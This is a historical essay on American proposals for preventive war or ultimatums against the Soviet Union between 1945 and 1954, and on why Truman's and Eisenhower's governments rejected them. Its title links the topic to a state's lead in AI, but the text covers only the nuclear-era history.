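# Eisenhower's rejection of preventive war against the Soviet Union, and how far his reasons apply to a lead in AI

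## What was preventive war, and who had called for it before 1953?

In the decade after the Second World War, the United States had a large lead over the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons and expected to lose it. Some American officers, officials and scientists argued that the country should use the lead while it lasted, by attacking the Soviet Union or threatening to. The proposal was several years old by the time it reached Dwight D. Eisenhower, president from January 1953 to January 1961. He heard it inside his own government, and his administration rejected it in its basic statements of security policy. A state that leads in advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and expects a rival to catch up could face a similar choice. How far Eisenhower's reasons apply to that state depends on exactly what he rejected.

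### Preventive war, pre-emption and deterrence

A preventive war is one that a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger, when the rival is neither attacking nor about to attack. Major General Orvil Anderson, commandant of the US Air War College, proposed one in 1950. TIME's *Background For War* (1950) quotes him as saying that, given the order, he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week". Anderson was worried about what those sites would make possible in a few years, and did not claim that Soviet bombers were already on their way.

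A pre-emptive attack is one that a state launches because it believes the enemy is about to strike. *NSC 68*, the National Security Council's long review of American strategy from April 1950, supported pre-emption. It called for armed forces alert enough to hit back at once and, "if possible, before the Soviet blow is actually delivered".

Deterrence means keeping an opponent from acting by making it expect too much harm in return. In July 1948, while the Soviet Union was blockading the western sectors of Berlin, President Harry Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe. These particular aircraft could not carry atomic bombs, but Holloway explains in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that Truman meant them as a signal that the United States would defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons if necessary.

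Advocates of preventive war had an interest in blurring the line between it and self-defence, and Anderson did so openly. He was the main writer of an official survey of the bombing of Japan, which *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) quotes. Anderson argued that an enemy who builds a force intended for America's eventual destruction has already committed an act of war, so destroying the force first is "defensive action and not aggression". By that reasoning, almost any attack on a hostile and growing power would count as defence rather than preventive war.

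### From monopoly to hydrogen bomb

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first, several years sooner than the CIA had thought probable. The Soviet Union did not yet have an arsenal. According to Holloway, its plants had produced enough plutonium for a second bomb only on 1 November and for a third only on 28 December. But the monopoly was over, and in January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to ignite a far larger thermonuclear one.

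In June 1950 North Korea invaded South Korea with Stalin's support. American troops fought there under the United Nations flag, China entered the war on North Korea's side late in the year, and the fighting lasted until an armistice in July 1953. On 1 November 1952, three days before Eisenhower won the presidential election, American scientists set off the "Mike" device in the Pacific. It yielded ten megatons, about 700 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. Eisenhower took office on 20 January 1953. That August the Soviet Union tested an intermediate type of hydrogen bomb.

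Any proposal to strike would have passed through a few institutions. In the National Security Council (NSC), the president and his senior officials debated security policy and commissioned numbered papers, such as NSC 68, each of which became policy when the president approved it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, were the principal military advisers to the president and the Secretary of Defense, according to Poole's *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (1998). They could therefore plan and recommend a war but not order one. Strategic Air Command had the bombers. The Army Air Forces had created it in March 1946 by renaming an existing command, according to Moody's Air Force history, and by the end of the decade American plans for a war with the Soviet Union centred on its atomic offensive.

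### The first advocates

Within the armed forces, the case for hitting first grew out of the theory of air power, which held that no defence could stop every bomber, so the surest protection was to destroy the bombers and their bases on the ground. Anderson had expressed the idea as early as 1943: "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit." Atomic bombs made it more dangerous to let even a few aircraft through.

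The most formal version came from a board that the Joint Chiefs had set up to evaluate Operation Crossroads, the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini atoll. Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired the board, which included generals and admirals. In December 1947 it advised the country to revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression" and to prepare to take the offensive before a potential enemy could do it significant damage. Gentile counts this as a proposal for preventive war. The wording leaves open whether the enemy had to be preparing an attack, which would make striking first pre-emption, or merely able to make one, which would make it preventive war.

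When the Joint Chiefs forwarded the report to the White House, they put brackets around the paragraphs in question and wrote that so large a change was a political decision for the president. They did not argue against the change. Secretary of Defense James Forrestal attached his own letter about possible legislation that would give the president a duty, after consulting the Cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent or hinder an atomic attack. Retaliation normally means a response to an attack that has already happened. Admiral Ralph Ofstie, a member of the board, was more direct, and in a classified memorandum of April 1948 he strongly advocated a preventive war with nuclear weapons. Truman's government never adopted such a policy.

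The best-known advocate of preventive war outside government was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, though he wanted an ultimatum. In an October 1946 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Russell called for an international authority with a monopoly of atomic weapons. He wanted the Western powers to press the Soviet Union to accept it, even at the risk of war. United Nations talks on international control of atomic energy, which had begun that year, failed. In November 1948 newspapers reported a talk by Russell at Westminster School in London as a call to fight before the Russians had the bomb; he protested that he had urged a threat and not an immediate attack. He was franker in a 1959 BBC interview, saying he had thought war might be necessary if the Soviet Union kept refusing, but had expected it to give way. If the other side refuses such an ultimatum, whoever issued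 it must either start the war or back down.

The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory who had worked on the atomic bomb, seems to have had no interest in ultimatums. The evidence is one much-repeated remark. An obituary article in *Life* magazine in February 1957 has him saying in 1950 that if people asked why not bomb the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today, and if they proposed five o'clock, he would ask why not one. Because this is a journalist's retelling of a quip after von Neumann's death, it is decent evidence of his mood in 1950 but poor evidence of any plan. The reasoning behind the quip is that if war is certain and the enemy is gaining strength, waiting only makes one's position worse.

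### What NSC 68 said against it

The Truman administration gave its fullest official answer to the idea of preventive war in the spring of 1950. After the Soviet atomic test and the Communist victory in China, Truman ordered a reappraisal of American policy. A group of State and Defense Department officials under Paul Nitze, head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, spent six weeks on it. They compared carrying on as before, withdrawing into isolation, going to war, and rapidly building up Western strength, and they recommended the build-up.

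Nitze's group took the case for war seriously. They reported its supporters' view that the Soviet Union was already at war with the West in every way but open fighting, and that free countries could mobilise properly only in the crisis of a war. The group called the second point "a powerful argument in the light of history". They also shared the fear behind the case for war, warning in NSC 68 that two large atomic forces facing each other might tempt one side to strike by surprise, and so incite war instead of deterring it. They thought that danger could arrive as early as 1954.

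Their practical objection was that the United States could not finish a preventive war. Its only effective offensive weapon was the atomic bomb, and the group estimated that atomic attack alone would not make the Soviet government surrender. Soviet armies could still overrun most or all of Europe and Asia. A long struggle would follow, and it would destroy the free institutions of Western Europe, which the Americans were supposedly defending. Military analysts agreed. According to Gentile, a committee reporting to the Joint Chiefs in May 1949 expected an atomic offensive against seventy Soviet cities to destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, but thought it might also unite the population and strengthen its will to fight.

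The moral objection began with the American public. Nitze's group wrote that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans. The public would probably rally once the war had begun, but the shock of being responsible for it would be "morally corrosive". Many would doubt that the war was just, or that their government had honestly tried every route to a peaceful settlement. Even more people abroad would share these doubts, especially in Western Europe. This would also hurt the United States politically, because a victor that much of the world regarded as the aggressor would find it hard to build a satisfactory international order and would be little closer to winning the contest of ideas.

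The practical objection in NSC 68 depended on how many bombs the United States had in 1950 and what they could destroy, so a larger arsenal might have removed it. NSC 68 introduced the moral and political considerations separately, with the words "Apart from this", and said that being imponderable made them no less weighty. It concluded that these considerations "rule out an attack" unless it is demonstrably a counter-attack to a blow that is on its way or about to be delivered. NSC 68 therefore ruled out preventive war but permitted pre-emption. It also said that the United States was not prepared to use its atomic superiority as a threat to force agreements on the Soviet Union, which ruled out Russell's ultimatum too.

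The Joint Chiefs endorsed the findings of the paper, which rejected preventive war, on 5 April 1950. They included General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff. Truman withheld approval because the build-up would clearly be expensive and Nitze's group had given no figures. Poole recounts that Truman said he would not "buy a pig in a poke" and sent the paper to the NSC for costing.

### Matthews, Anderson and Truman's reply

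NSC 68 was secret, and the public argument broke out before Truman had approved it. On 25 August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews spoke at the Boston naval shipyard. According to *What Are We Waiting For*, an online history of the controversy, he said that the American revolutionaries had been "aggressors for freedom" and that their descendants should become "aggressors for peace". He said the country should first get ready to resist any attack, then declare that it would pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Matthews was proposing war as a way to make the other side cooperate, which puts him nearer to Russell than to Anderson.

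The State Department immediately said that Matthews had not been describing American policy in his speech, and that the government was against "instituting a war of any kind", according to Fay's (1950) Associated Press report, *Military, State Department Heads Wrangle Over Threat Of Global War With Russia*. Matthews replied that he had spoken for himself and that he stood by what he had said. Earlier that week, General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in the Far East, had been forced to withdraw a message to a veterans' convention that contradicted the president's views on Formosa (Taiwan).

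Anderson's interview appeared within days. He had been teaching the same doctrine at the Air War College since 1947. He argued that most of an enemy's bombers would get through, so the only real defence was to destroy the enemy's air power at its source, and an attack for that purpose was therefore defensive. His lectures had caused no fuss among officers, but after the newspaper interview Vandenberg removed him from his post. The Air Force then gave him a training wing in Texas that, as TIME observed, trained aircraft mechanics and had nothing to do with global strategy. He retired before the end of the year.

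In a broadcast about Korea on 1 September 1950, Truman said that the United States did not believe in aggressive or preventive war, which he called "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries" (Truman Library, 1950). He gave none of NSC 68's practical grounds, and could hardly have said publicly that an atomic attack would fail to defeat the Soviet Union. In his memoirs he wrote that many in the military had wanted such a war, and that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Matthews's speech had angered Truman, but he did not dismiss him. In 1951 he nominated Matthews as ambassador to Ireland, a job that Matthews had long wanted, according to TIME's *The Administration Off to Ireland*.

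The discussion continued despite the disavowal. In October, Air Force Magazine (1950), the journal of a private association of airmen, wrote that it opposed starting any war, "even preventive ones", but spent most of a page defending Anderson's reasoning. It compared the Soviet Union to a gunman on the Western frontier who has announced in the town square that he means to kill you. It criticized Anderson's timing and asked policymakers to give his views weight. Members of the public wrote to Matthews in support, and a man in New York sent him the lyrics of a marching song called "What Are We Waiting For". Many of these supporters did not know how few bombs the country had or how hard it would be to deliver them.

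It is hard to know how many people agreed, because those who write to a politician after a speech are not a representative sample of the country. Bernard Brodie, one of the first academic strategists of the nuclear age, later recalled that preventive war was a live issue before 1950 among "a very small but earnest minority" of Americans, and his judgement is probably more reliable than the letters. That minority included people with access to the war plans.

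The Korean War was the strongest argument for NSC 68, which Truman approved in September 1950. Requests for military spending rose from less than $13 billion that spring to more than $60 billion in 1951. The buildup gained time, as Nitze's group had intended, but it also provided the means for a much heavier attack, which weakened the group's practical case against launching one. The Mike test weakened that case further, because a few weapons of that size could do what the atomic bombs of 1949 could not. The same would be true of Soviet weapons once they existed. Eisenhower read a report on the test after his election, and it troubled him. In his inaugural address in January 1953, he spoke of science as ready to give mankind "the power to erase human life from this planet".

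## Who in the Eisenhower government wanted to act before the Soviet Union caught up?

When Eisenhower took office, the United States had many times more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, but several of his advisers expected this advantage to matter little within a few years. Between the spring of 1953 and the summer of 1954, officers and officials made five proposals for using it before then. A planning group under the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested bringing on a war. The steering committee of a presidential policy exercise, the Air Force staff and a colonel at the Air War College each proposed threats or pressure that could have led to war. The Joint Chiefs themselves asked only for firmer diplomacy.

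### An advantage with an end date

The American arsenal grew quickly during the Korean War. In June 1950 the United States had between 250 and 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could carry them to Soviet targets. *Striking First*, a RAND Corporation study of preventive and pre-emptive attack (Mueller, Castillo, Morgan and colleagues, 2006), puts the American total at about 1,000 bombs by the summer of 1953 and the Soviet total at about 50 in 1952.

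This ratio reassured American planners less than one might expect, because they worried about the size of the Soviet arsenal. "Atomic plenty" was then the term for the point at which the Soviet Union would have enough weapons to cripple the United States, however many the United States had. After that, building another thousand American bombs would not make American cities safe again.

On 19 January 1953, the last full day of Truman's presidency, the National Security Council ordered a study of the damage the Soviet Union could do to the United States up to July 1955. A retired Air Force general named Edwards chaired the Special Evaluation Subcommittee, which carried out the study. In the Council's *Summary Evaluation of the Net Capability of the USSR*, the subcommittee judged that the most damaging attack would be one in which Soviet bombers struck American bomber bases at home and abroad,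 and used everything they had left on cities, industry and centres of government.

Most of those bombers would be Tu-4s, comparable to the American B-29. They could reach targets across the United States only on one-way missions. The subcommittee expected a fifth of the aircraft to turn back and a tenth of the rest to fail for reasons other than combat. It expected American defences in 1953 to shoot down about 7 percent of the bombers that reached them, and a tenth of the bombs dropped to miss badly or fail to explode. At these rates, about 60 of every 100 bombers would deliver a working bomb near its target. By 1955, with better American fighters and the first anti-aircraft missiles, the number would fall to about 47. But by then the Soviet Union would have far more bombs, each about five times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

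| Subcommittee's estimate | Mid-1953 | Mid-1955 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic weapons | 120 | 300 |
| Attacking bombers shot down before dropping their bombs | 7% | 27% |
| American atomic bombers destroyed or badly damaged | 24% | 30% |
| Casualties, at most | 9 million | 12.5 million |
| Share of American industrial production paralysed at first | one third | two thirds |

Up to half of the casualties might be deaths, although the subcommittee thought the real total could be as low as half the maximum. It called its damage figures approximations because nobody had properly studied how vulnerable the targets were. It assumed the Soviet Union would achieve complete surprise, and it offered no opinion on whether Soviet leaders wanted to attack. The Joint Chiefs' representative declined to agree or disagree with the result.

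Both sides of the later argument could find support in these estimates. Those who wanted to act early could cite the growth in the danger over only two years, while those who preferred to wait could cite the subcommittee's conclusion that, even in 1955, the United States would still be able to retaliate powerfully and go on to fight the war successfully. The subcommittee had also assumed that the Soviet Union would have no deliverable thermonuclear weapon before mid-1955, which looked optimistic after the Soviet test of August 1953.

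A year later the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1954) expected the Soviet Union to have "neutralized" American atomic superiority in the latter part of fiscal years 1956 to 1959, or roughly 1957 to 1959, because fiscal years then began in July. Nitze's group had warned in 1950 that the danger of a surprise attack might arrive as early as 1954. The two forecasts were of slightly different things, but the date of greatest danger was moving later as American production grew. That weakened any argument that the country had to act immediately, since a similar argument in 1950 would have been several years too early.

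### Project Solarium and the alternative that no team studied

From the start, Eisenhower's first big policy review, Project Solarium, addressed the fear that the Soviet Union would catch up. On 13 May 1953 the NSC discussed how to end the Korean War. Walter Bedell Smith, the acting secretary of state, thought the boldest course would probably leave the United States in the best position. Vice President Richard Nixon argued that the Council should decide about Korea only in light of the longer-term problem that the Soviet Union would one day have enough atomic weapons "to deal us a critical blow" and take the initiative in foreign policy away from the United States. Eisenhower agreed and, as Mueller and colleagues recount, added that Solarium "was being initiated with this precise problem in mind".

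In Project Solarium, named after the White House sunroom where Eisenhower and his advisers had discussed the idea, three teams would each make the best possible case for a different policy towards the Soviet Union and present it to the president and the NSC. Eisenhower put General H. A. Craig, the commandant of the National War College, in charge of organizing the work (Eisenhower, 1953, *Memorandum by the President to the Secretary of State*). Smith sat on the committee that oversaw it, with Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, and Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's special assistant for national security. In November 1950, when he was running the CIA, Smith had asked his NSC colleagues how far the country would let itself be driven before it attacked "the problem at its heart, namely Moscow".

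To keep the work secret, the planners suggested disguising the teams as a board reviewing national security education and telling outside experts only that they were helping with a War College project. According to *Solarium at 70*, a National Defense University study, the teams worked for six weeks in the War College's basement in Washington.

George Kennan, the diplomat who had formulated the policy of containing Soviet expansion, led Task Force A. It had to defend and improve that policy without materially raising the risk of general war, the official term for all-out war between the blocs. Task Force B's policy was to draw a line around the Soviet bloc and threaten general war if Soviet forces or their allies crossed it. Task Force C had to plan for rollback, which meant forcing existing communist governments from power.

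The teams disagreed about whether time favoured the West. According to Lay's (1953) *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary*, Kennan's team, Task Force A, was instructed to assume that time could work for the free world. On this assumption, if the West stayed strong for a period of years, Soviet power would decline until it no longer threatened American security. The team did not have to prove this, but its own findings fitted the assumption. It judged the risk of general war to be "not high" and thought the American economy could afford a defence programme of about $40 billion a year for ten years or more. It worried more that the public would lose interest and let the country disarm gradually. It accepted that Soviet leaders would soon be able to do massive damage to American cities, though presumably not without suffering the same in return.

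Task Force C held that "time has been working against us". It thought the Soviet Union would not fall apart unaided but the United States could shake it apart, and it wanted a much larger defence budget and bolder use of military force for political ends. It ruled out starting a general war but insisted that the United States be willing to risk one. The published version of its report omits part of the argument, so the team may have gone further than that version shows.

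In the spring of 1953, the project's steering committee recommended studying a fourth alternative, under which the United States would give Moscow two years to come to terms or face the prospect of general war. Mueller and colleagues write that Eisenhower's senior foreign policy advisers summarily rejected the idea, and none of the three teams worked on it.

The fourth alternative was an ultimatum with the same weakness as Russell's, because the United States would have had to fight or back down if Moscow refused. The two-year deadline would also have given Soviet leaders who meant to refuse time to prepare. An ultimatum delivered in mid-1953 would have expired in mid-1955. By then, the Special Evaluation Subcommittee estimated, the Soviet Union would have two and a half times as many atomic weapons. A shorter deadline would have avoided this problem but made the offer of terms look like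 a pretext.

The early rejection also kept the ultimatum out of the review's main debate, because it had no team to argue for it. Each of the other policies had a team of specialists who worked out its costs and military requirements and defended it before the president on 16 July. Eisenhower gave his own view of general war at that briefing, and then hoped the three teams would produce one combined policy. They told Cutler that they had fundamental differences and could produce only a watered-down compromise, which annoyed the president. The basic policy paper that followed in October included very little of Task Force C's programme.

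### The Air Force's "Coming National Crisis"

While the NSC staff was reviewing the Solarium reports, the Air Force produced a more pessimistic study, "The Coming National Crisis". Robert M. Lee sent it to the Air Force chief of staff, General Nathan Twining, on 21 August 1953, the month of the Soviet thermonuclear test. Twining briefed the other Joint Chiefs on it.

Air Force planners warned that the United States would soon be in a "militarily unmanageable" position. They said it would have to choose before then between leaving its safety in the hands of Soviet leaders, whom they called "proven barbarians", and preparing its forces to back decisions that "might involve general war".

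The planners did not say which decisions they had in mind. They could have meant an ultimatum, an attempt to free Eastern Europe or an outright attack. The Crossroads board had been similarly vague in 1947. In both cases, vagueness let officers press for the forces and the state of mind that an early war would require, while leaving it to the president to call for war. The paper is best read as a call to accept the risk of general war, although its tone suggests that some of the planners would have gone further.

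The Air Force presented the choice as one between trusting Moscow and being ready for general war. This also left out deterrence, which the government was already pursuing and which does not rely on an enemy's goodwill. To show that the position would become unmanageable, the Air Force needed to argue that deterrence would fail once both sides could do terrible damage. Deterrence might have failed then, but the growth of the Soviet stockpile was not enough to prove that it would.

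The Air Force also stood to gain from a strategy built around bombers. Mueller and colleagues observe that policymakers were well aware of this when airmen called for striking first just after the Second World War. This interest gave civilians a reason to discount the 1953 analysis, though it does not make the analysis wrong. The other Chiefs evidently did not adopt Twining's paper as a joint position. When they wrote to the secretary of defense ten months later, also about the time left before the Soviet Union caught up, they asked for much less.

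### Project Control

Colonel Raymond Sleeper of the Air War College had the most elaborate plan. He drew on "air control", the British practice of policing colonial territories with aircraft instead of large ground forces, and asked whether the United States could use air power to control a great power's behaviour. In 1953 Air Force headquarters directed the Air University, the Air War College's parent institution, to study the question. In the U.S. Air Force's *War Gaming Project Control* (1954), General Richard Lindsay, the service's director of plans, described the goal as operations "to control Russia to the end that Soviet behavior would accord" with American policies.

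The Air Force called the project unusually significant but would not fund it on the scale Sleeper wanted. He asked for nearly $220,000 and a staff of almost 100, but began work in August 1953 with two officers, four civilians and a stenographer. To make up the shortfall, he used money from a research institute on the base and help from more than 100 student officers and a group of academic consultants, including the economist Walt Rostow and the anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn. Orvil Anderson, by then retired, also gave advice.

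Sleeper's teams first studied Germany and Japan between 1930 and 1950, to see whether the Western powers could have restrained them by controlling the air. They then wrote three volumes on the Soviet Union. The researchers argued at length about what Soviet leaders wanted most. Some thought it was world conquest, but the prevailing view was that Moscow's first priority was to keep the Communist regime in power and the country secure. That view suited the project, because a government that puts survival first will give in when its survival is threatened. But such a government should also be fairly easy to deter, which made the project less necessary and gave the United States less reason to act quickly.

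The plan had three phases. In the first, persuasion, American aircraft would patrol across the Arctic to the edge of Soviet territory and fly reconnaissance missions deep inside it, while the United States worked to unify Germany and dismantle the Iron Curtain. If the Soviet government did not change its behaviour, the United States would move to the second phase, pressure, which covered both limited and general war, according to Lindsay. The third phase, administration, dealt with postwar operations. Sleeper's teams had searched the army, the Communist Party, the security police and other parts of Soviet society for groups that might replace the country's rulers.

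The pressure phase centred on an atomic offensive. Sleeper's planners did not want to begin by destroying cities, and proposed to aim mainly at military targets, especially the long-range bombers. They would increase the pressure gradually to give the Soviet government a chance to negotiate. The project's papers include a warning from Kennan that if atomic bombs fell on Moscow and Leningrad, the Russians would conclude that the Americans were barbarians bent on destroying their society, and would fight on indefinitely. The planners also recommended redefining aggression to include clear signs that the Soviet Union was preparing an attack, which would justify a pre-emptive strike. As with Anderson's argument in the 1940s, how useful this definition is to someone who wants to strike first depends on how early in the preparations a sign can count as clear.

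Project Control therefore lay between threatening war and planning one. In its first phase, the United States would only try to persuade Soviet leaders, but the persuasion relied on their knowing what would come next. Under the plan, American leaders would go on to that next step if the Soviets refused. Sleeper's planners assumed that the United States would keep its superiority in weapons and delivery until at least 1957, and that its power to coerce would end when the Soviet Union reached parity.

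Sleeper briefed Air Force commanders in May 1954, and then the secretary of defense, as well as Cutler, Allen Dulles and Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Radford was enthusiastic. He believed the United States already had the military means to carry out the plan, and he wanted to take it to the White House. But he thought controlling the Soviet Union would be practical only if the allies agreed unanimously. The governments of Western Europe, which lay within reach of the Soviet army, seem unlikely to have all consented to such a campaign.

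In July the Air Force asked the CIA to help test the persuasion phase in a four-month war game. The agency agreed to send an officer, but its planner Richard Bissell said that taking part should not imply support for the project or its conclusions. Sleeper went back to a bomber unit later that year, and without him the more aggressive proposals soon faded. The idea of reconnaissance flights lasted longer, and one of Sleeper's briefings may have contributed to the development of the U-2 spy plane, which the United States later flew over the Soviet Union.

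### The Advance Study Group and Ridgway's objection

The Joint Chiefs' Advance Study Group made the most direct proposal. In May 1954 its members briefed Eisenhower on a paper in which they asked the government to consider "deliberately precipitating war with the USSR" soon, before the Soviet Union had enough thermonuclear weapons to be "a real menace" to the continental United States.

This was preventive war in the strict sense, since the group did not suggest that a Soviet attack was coming. Unlike the Solarium steering committee, the group also did not offer terms that Moscow might accept to avoid the war. "Precipitating" could mean openly attacking the Soviet Union or provoking it into a move that would give the United States grounds to fight. Provocation might have been easier to defend in public, but it would have given up the surprise on which a first strike depends.

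General Matthew Ridgway, the Army chief of staff, objected in a memorandum for the record on 17 May. He considered the proposal contrary to every principle on which the nation was founded and thought the great mass of the American people would find it abhorrent. Nitze's group had made the second point in 1950, predicting that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans. Neither point depended on how many bombs the United States had, so the Advance Study Group could not have answered Ridgway by showing that the war was winnable.

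Ridgway also had other reasons to dislike a strategy of early atomic war. In *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1953-1954*, the Chiefs' official history, Watson (1998) describes how Eisenhower's defence policy built up atomic striking power at the expense of conventional forces, and remarks that years in their own services inevitably shaped the Chiefs' views. An Army general was less likely than an airman to believe that bombing could settle a war. Still, Ridgway was writing for the file and had no audience to impress, which makes it more likely that he meant what he wrote about principle.

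Mueller and colleagues quote the group's words from the same memorandum, so the quotations come through Ridgway, who strongly opposed the idea. He probably copied the phrases accurately, but he had little reason to record any conditions or doubts that the group attached to them. The group may also have been setting out an extreme option for its superiors to consider, as planning staffs often do. Eisenhower's response to the briefing was noncommittal.

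### What the Joint Chiefs asked for in June 1954

Five weeks after Ridgway wrote his objection, the Joint Chiefs gave the secretary of defense, Charles Wilson, their own view of what to do while the advantage lasted. Their memorandum, which Radford signed on 23 June 1954, was about negotiations with the Soviet bloc. The Chiefs thought recent conferences in Berlin and Geneva had gone badly, and the government was reviewing its policy on disarmament, which they regarded as hopeless.

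The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the West should formulate its just demands and press for them "while the United States still holds atomic superiority". They called this the "obvious conclusion" to draw from Soviet behavior. Soviet leaders, they wrote, divided the world into two camps, expected to win all of it, and treated a concession by the other side as a sign that they should hold out for more. In this way they had brought some 800 million people under their control since 1945, even though the United States had at first been the only country with atomic weapons and had then kept a large lead. The Chiefs expected worse once that lead was gone.

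Their actual requests were fairly modest. They wanted the United States to stop trying to negotiate agreements on disarmament, atomic energy or other world issues until the Soviet Union showed a basic change of attitude, and to say so publicly and often. They also wanted it to convince Soviet leaders that it would not accept further communist expansion and would answer aggression in ways that put their regime at grave risk. It should try to persuade its allies to share this sense of urgency, but be ready to act without some of them on occasion.

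The Chiefs recommended diplomacy and deterrence. They proposed no attack and set no deadline, and their threat applied only if the Soviet Union committed aggression. They also placed their advice within existing national policy. Anyone who cites the memorandum as a call for preventive war is confusing its urgent tone with what it recommends.

In one passage the Chiefs went further, writing that the Soviet Union would make no real concessions until it believed that failing to settle the major issues would endanger the regime. By this reasoning, refusing a settlement would be enough to put the regime in danger, even without any new Soviet aggression. A government that acted on this idea would have been close to the Solarium committee's ultimatum. The Chiefs did not repeat the idea in their conclusions, which again dealt with aggression and the response to it.

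One weakness in the argument concerned the Iron Curtain. The Chiefs listed eight actions, all or at least some of which would show Soviet good faith, including releasing the countries of Eastern Europe, withdrawing Soviet forces behind their own borders and removing the Iron Curtain. But earlier in the memorandum they had called the Iron Curtain "an essential measure of self-preservation" for the Soviet regime. If they were right, firmness alone was unlikely to bring it down, and the wait for a change of attitude would be long.

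The Chiefs' historical evidence was also ambiguous. The Soviet Union had expanded during years of American atomic monopoly and superiority, and the Chiefs took this to mean that the United States had failed to exploit its advantage. It could equally mean that the advantage was hard to exploit, because Soviet leaders did not believe that Americans would start an atomic war over Poland or Czechoslovakia. In that case, three or four more years of superiority would have added little bargaining power unless the United States became willing to carry out the threat.

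The memorandum also shows how the allies limited the United States' use of its lead. The Chiefs complained that growing fear of Soviet atomic weapons was making the principal allies more willing to seek agreements "at whatever cost". Those allies were closer to the Soviet Union and had less reason to see its power as a problem that would arise only in the late 1950s. The Chiefs denied that they wanted to do without the allies.

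They asked Wilson to pass their views to the NSC, which was reviewing its basic policy that summer. In December, John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, answered their argument for a harder line.

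## Did Eisenhower himself consider starting a war?

Eisenhower rejected preventive war in public, both before and after he became president, but he was less definite in private. In September 1953 he wrote to John Foster Dulles that the country might one day have to consider starting a war. In May 1954 he gave a noncommittal response to the Advance Study Group's briefing on deliberately bringing about a war. Historians report that in June he asked the National Security Council whether the United States should get ready to fight the Soviet Union. In August he told reporters that he would not even listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war. Neither the letter to Dulles nor the question to the Council was a decision, and what he meant by them depends on the arguments he was having at the time.

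### In public: Pittsburgh, October 1950

Eisenhower made his best-known early statement on preventive war while he was president of Columbia University. WIST (2016), a quotations website, places the speech at the Carnegie Institute in Pittsburgh on 19 October 1950, seven weeks after Truman had called preventive war the weapon of dictators. The website prints only the lines on preventive war. In the full text, in Eisenhower's *Pre-Presidential Speeches*, those lines are part of a longer argument about how to defend a free country without suffocating its freedom.

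He told his audience that this would take honest and clearly stated aims, support for the European allies, and American armed strength. He did not want large American forces stationed permanently in fixed positions overseas, because their expense would outweigh their military value. He preferred mobile reserves and the power to retaliate "at the source of aggression". He said some people had suggested a preventive war because defence would still be very expensive and nobody could know where or when an attack would come.

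The people Eisenhower described in Pittsburgh worried about having to pay for defence indefinitely, unlike the Air Force planners of 1953. He returned to this worry in private three years later.

In reply, Eisenhower admitted that his hatred of war might be blinding him to the arguments. But he thought there was "no such thing as a preventive war". He said no one had explained "how war prevents war" or could explain away the fact that "war creates the conditions that beget war".

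Eisenhower's first objection is weak. Anderson could easily have explained how one war might prevent another, because destroyed bombers and plutonium plants cannot be used in a later attack. The second objection is better because it is about what happens after a victory. Nitze's group had made a related point in NSC 68. Eisenhower did not develop this objection, and it does not depend on atomic weapons, which he did not mention in the passage.

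Eisenhower proposed deterrence instead of preventive war. An alert force would "parry the first rush" while the United States promptly began a crushing offensive against the attacker. He was also fairly confident about the long run. He said that a dictatorship was, in historical terms, "a government of temporary duration", which either stagnated or fell, and he was prepared for the crisis to last ten years. That belief gave him less reason to fight early, although he also thought that Soviet leaders would try to destroy freedom elsewhere precisely because their own system could not compete with it.

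### In public: the news conference of August 1954

On 11 August 1954, Ray Scherer of NBC told Eisenhower that more and more people, some of them "in high places", seemed to be suggesting a preventive war with the communist world, and asked for his view. Eisenhower began by saying that he had first heard the term in the early days of Hitler, and that if the words meant anything, they meant "some sort of quick police action" to avoid "a terrific cataclysm of destruction later" (Eisenhower, 1954, *The President's News Conference*).

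He then said that such a war, if it involved nuclear weapons, would leave several cities in ruins, many thousands of people dead, injured and "mangled", and transport and sanitation destroyed. The war would itself be a cataclysm, so it could not be a quick action to avert one. "That isn't preventive war; that is war," he said. He called preventive war "an impossibility today" and added that he did not believe there was such a thing.

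Eisenhower's definition of preventive war is much narrower than the usual one, which sets no limit on a war's length or death toll. His required the war to be quick and small, and he pointed out that a nuclear war would be neither. Someone who wanted to strike early could have accepted all of this and replied that losing several cities in 1954 was better than losing dozens in 1959, a comparison Eisenhower did not make.

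He also did not say whose cities he meant. If he meant American ones, his argument depended on the Soviet Union's ability to hit back, and would be weaker against an enemy that could not. If he meant Soviet cities too, he was counting enemy deaths as part of the disaster, which is close to a moral objection.

Chalmers Roberts of the *Washington Post* pointed out that the president had given only military reasons and asked whether he had any others. Eisenhower answered with a story from Arthur Conan Doyle's novel *The White Company*, about a monk who had seven reasons for leaving the church. The first was that he had been thrown out, so nobody needed to hear the other six. Eisenhower said there were "all sorts of reasons, moral and political and everything else", but the idea was so unthinkable in present conditions that he saw no use in going further.

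Eisenhower gave the practical reason and only mentioned that moral ones existed, which was almost the reverse of what Truman had done in his 1950 broadcast. If Eisenhower was right that the war could not be quick, it made no difference that he didn't explain the other reasons. But anyone who thought a surprise attack could destroy the Soviet bombers on the ground would still have needed to hear the other six.

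Elsewhere in the news conference, Eisenhower was optimistic. He listed the end of the fighting in Korea and Indochina and the recent agreements over Iran and Suez, and said the West now had a better chance to build something that communist pressure could not break. He believed that if the West worked intelligently, "there will be no war". Seven weeks earlier, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had told the secretary of defense that the struggle had reached "a precarious if not critical stage". Eisenhower evidently did not share their gloom, or did not want the public to feel it.

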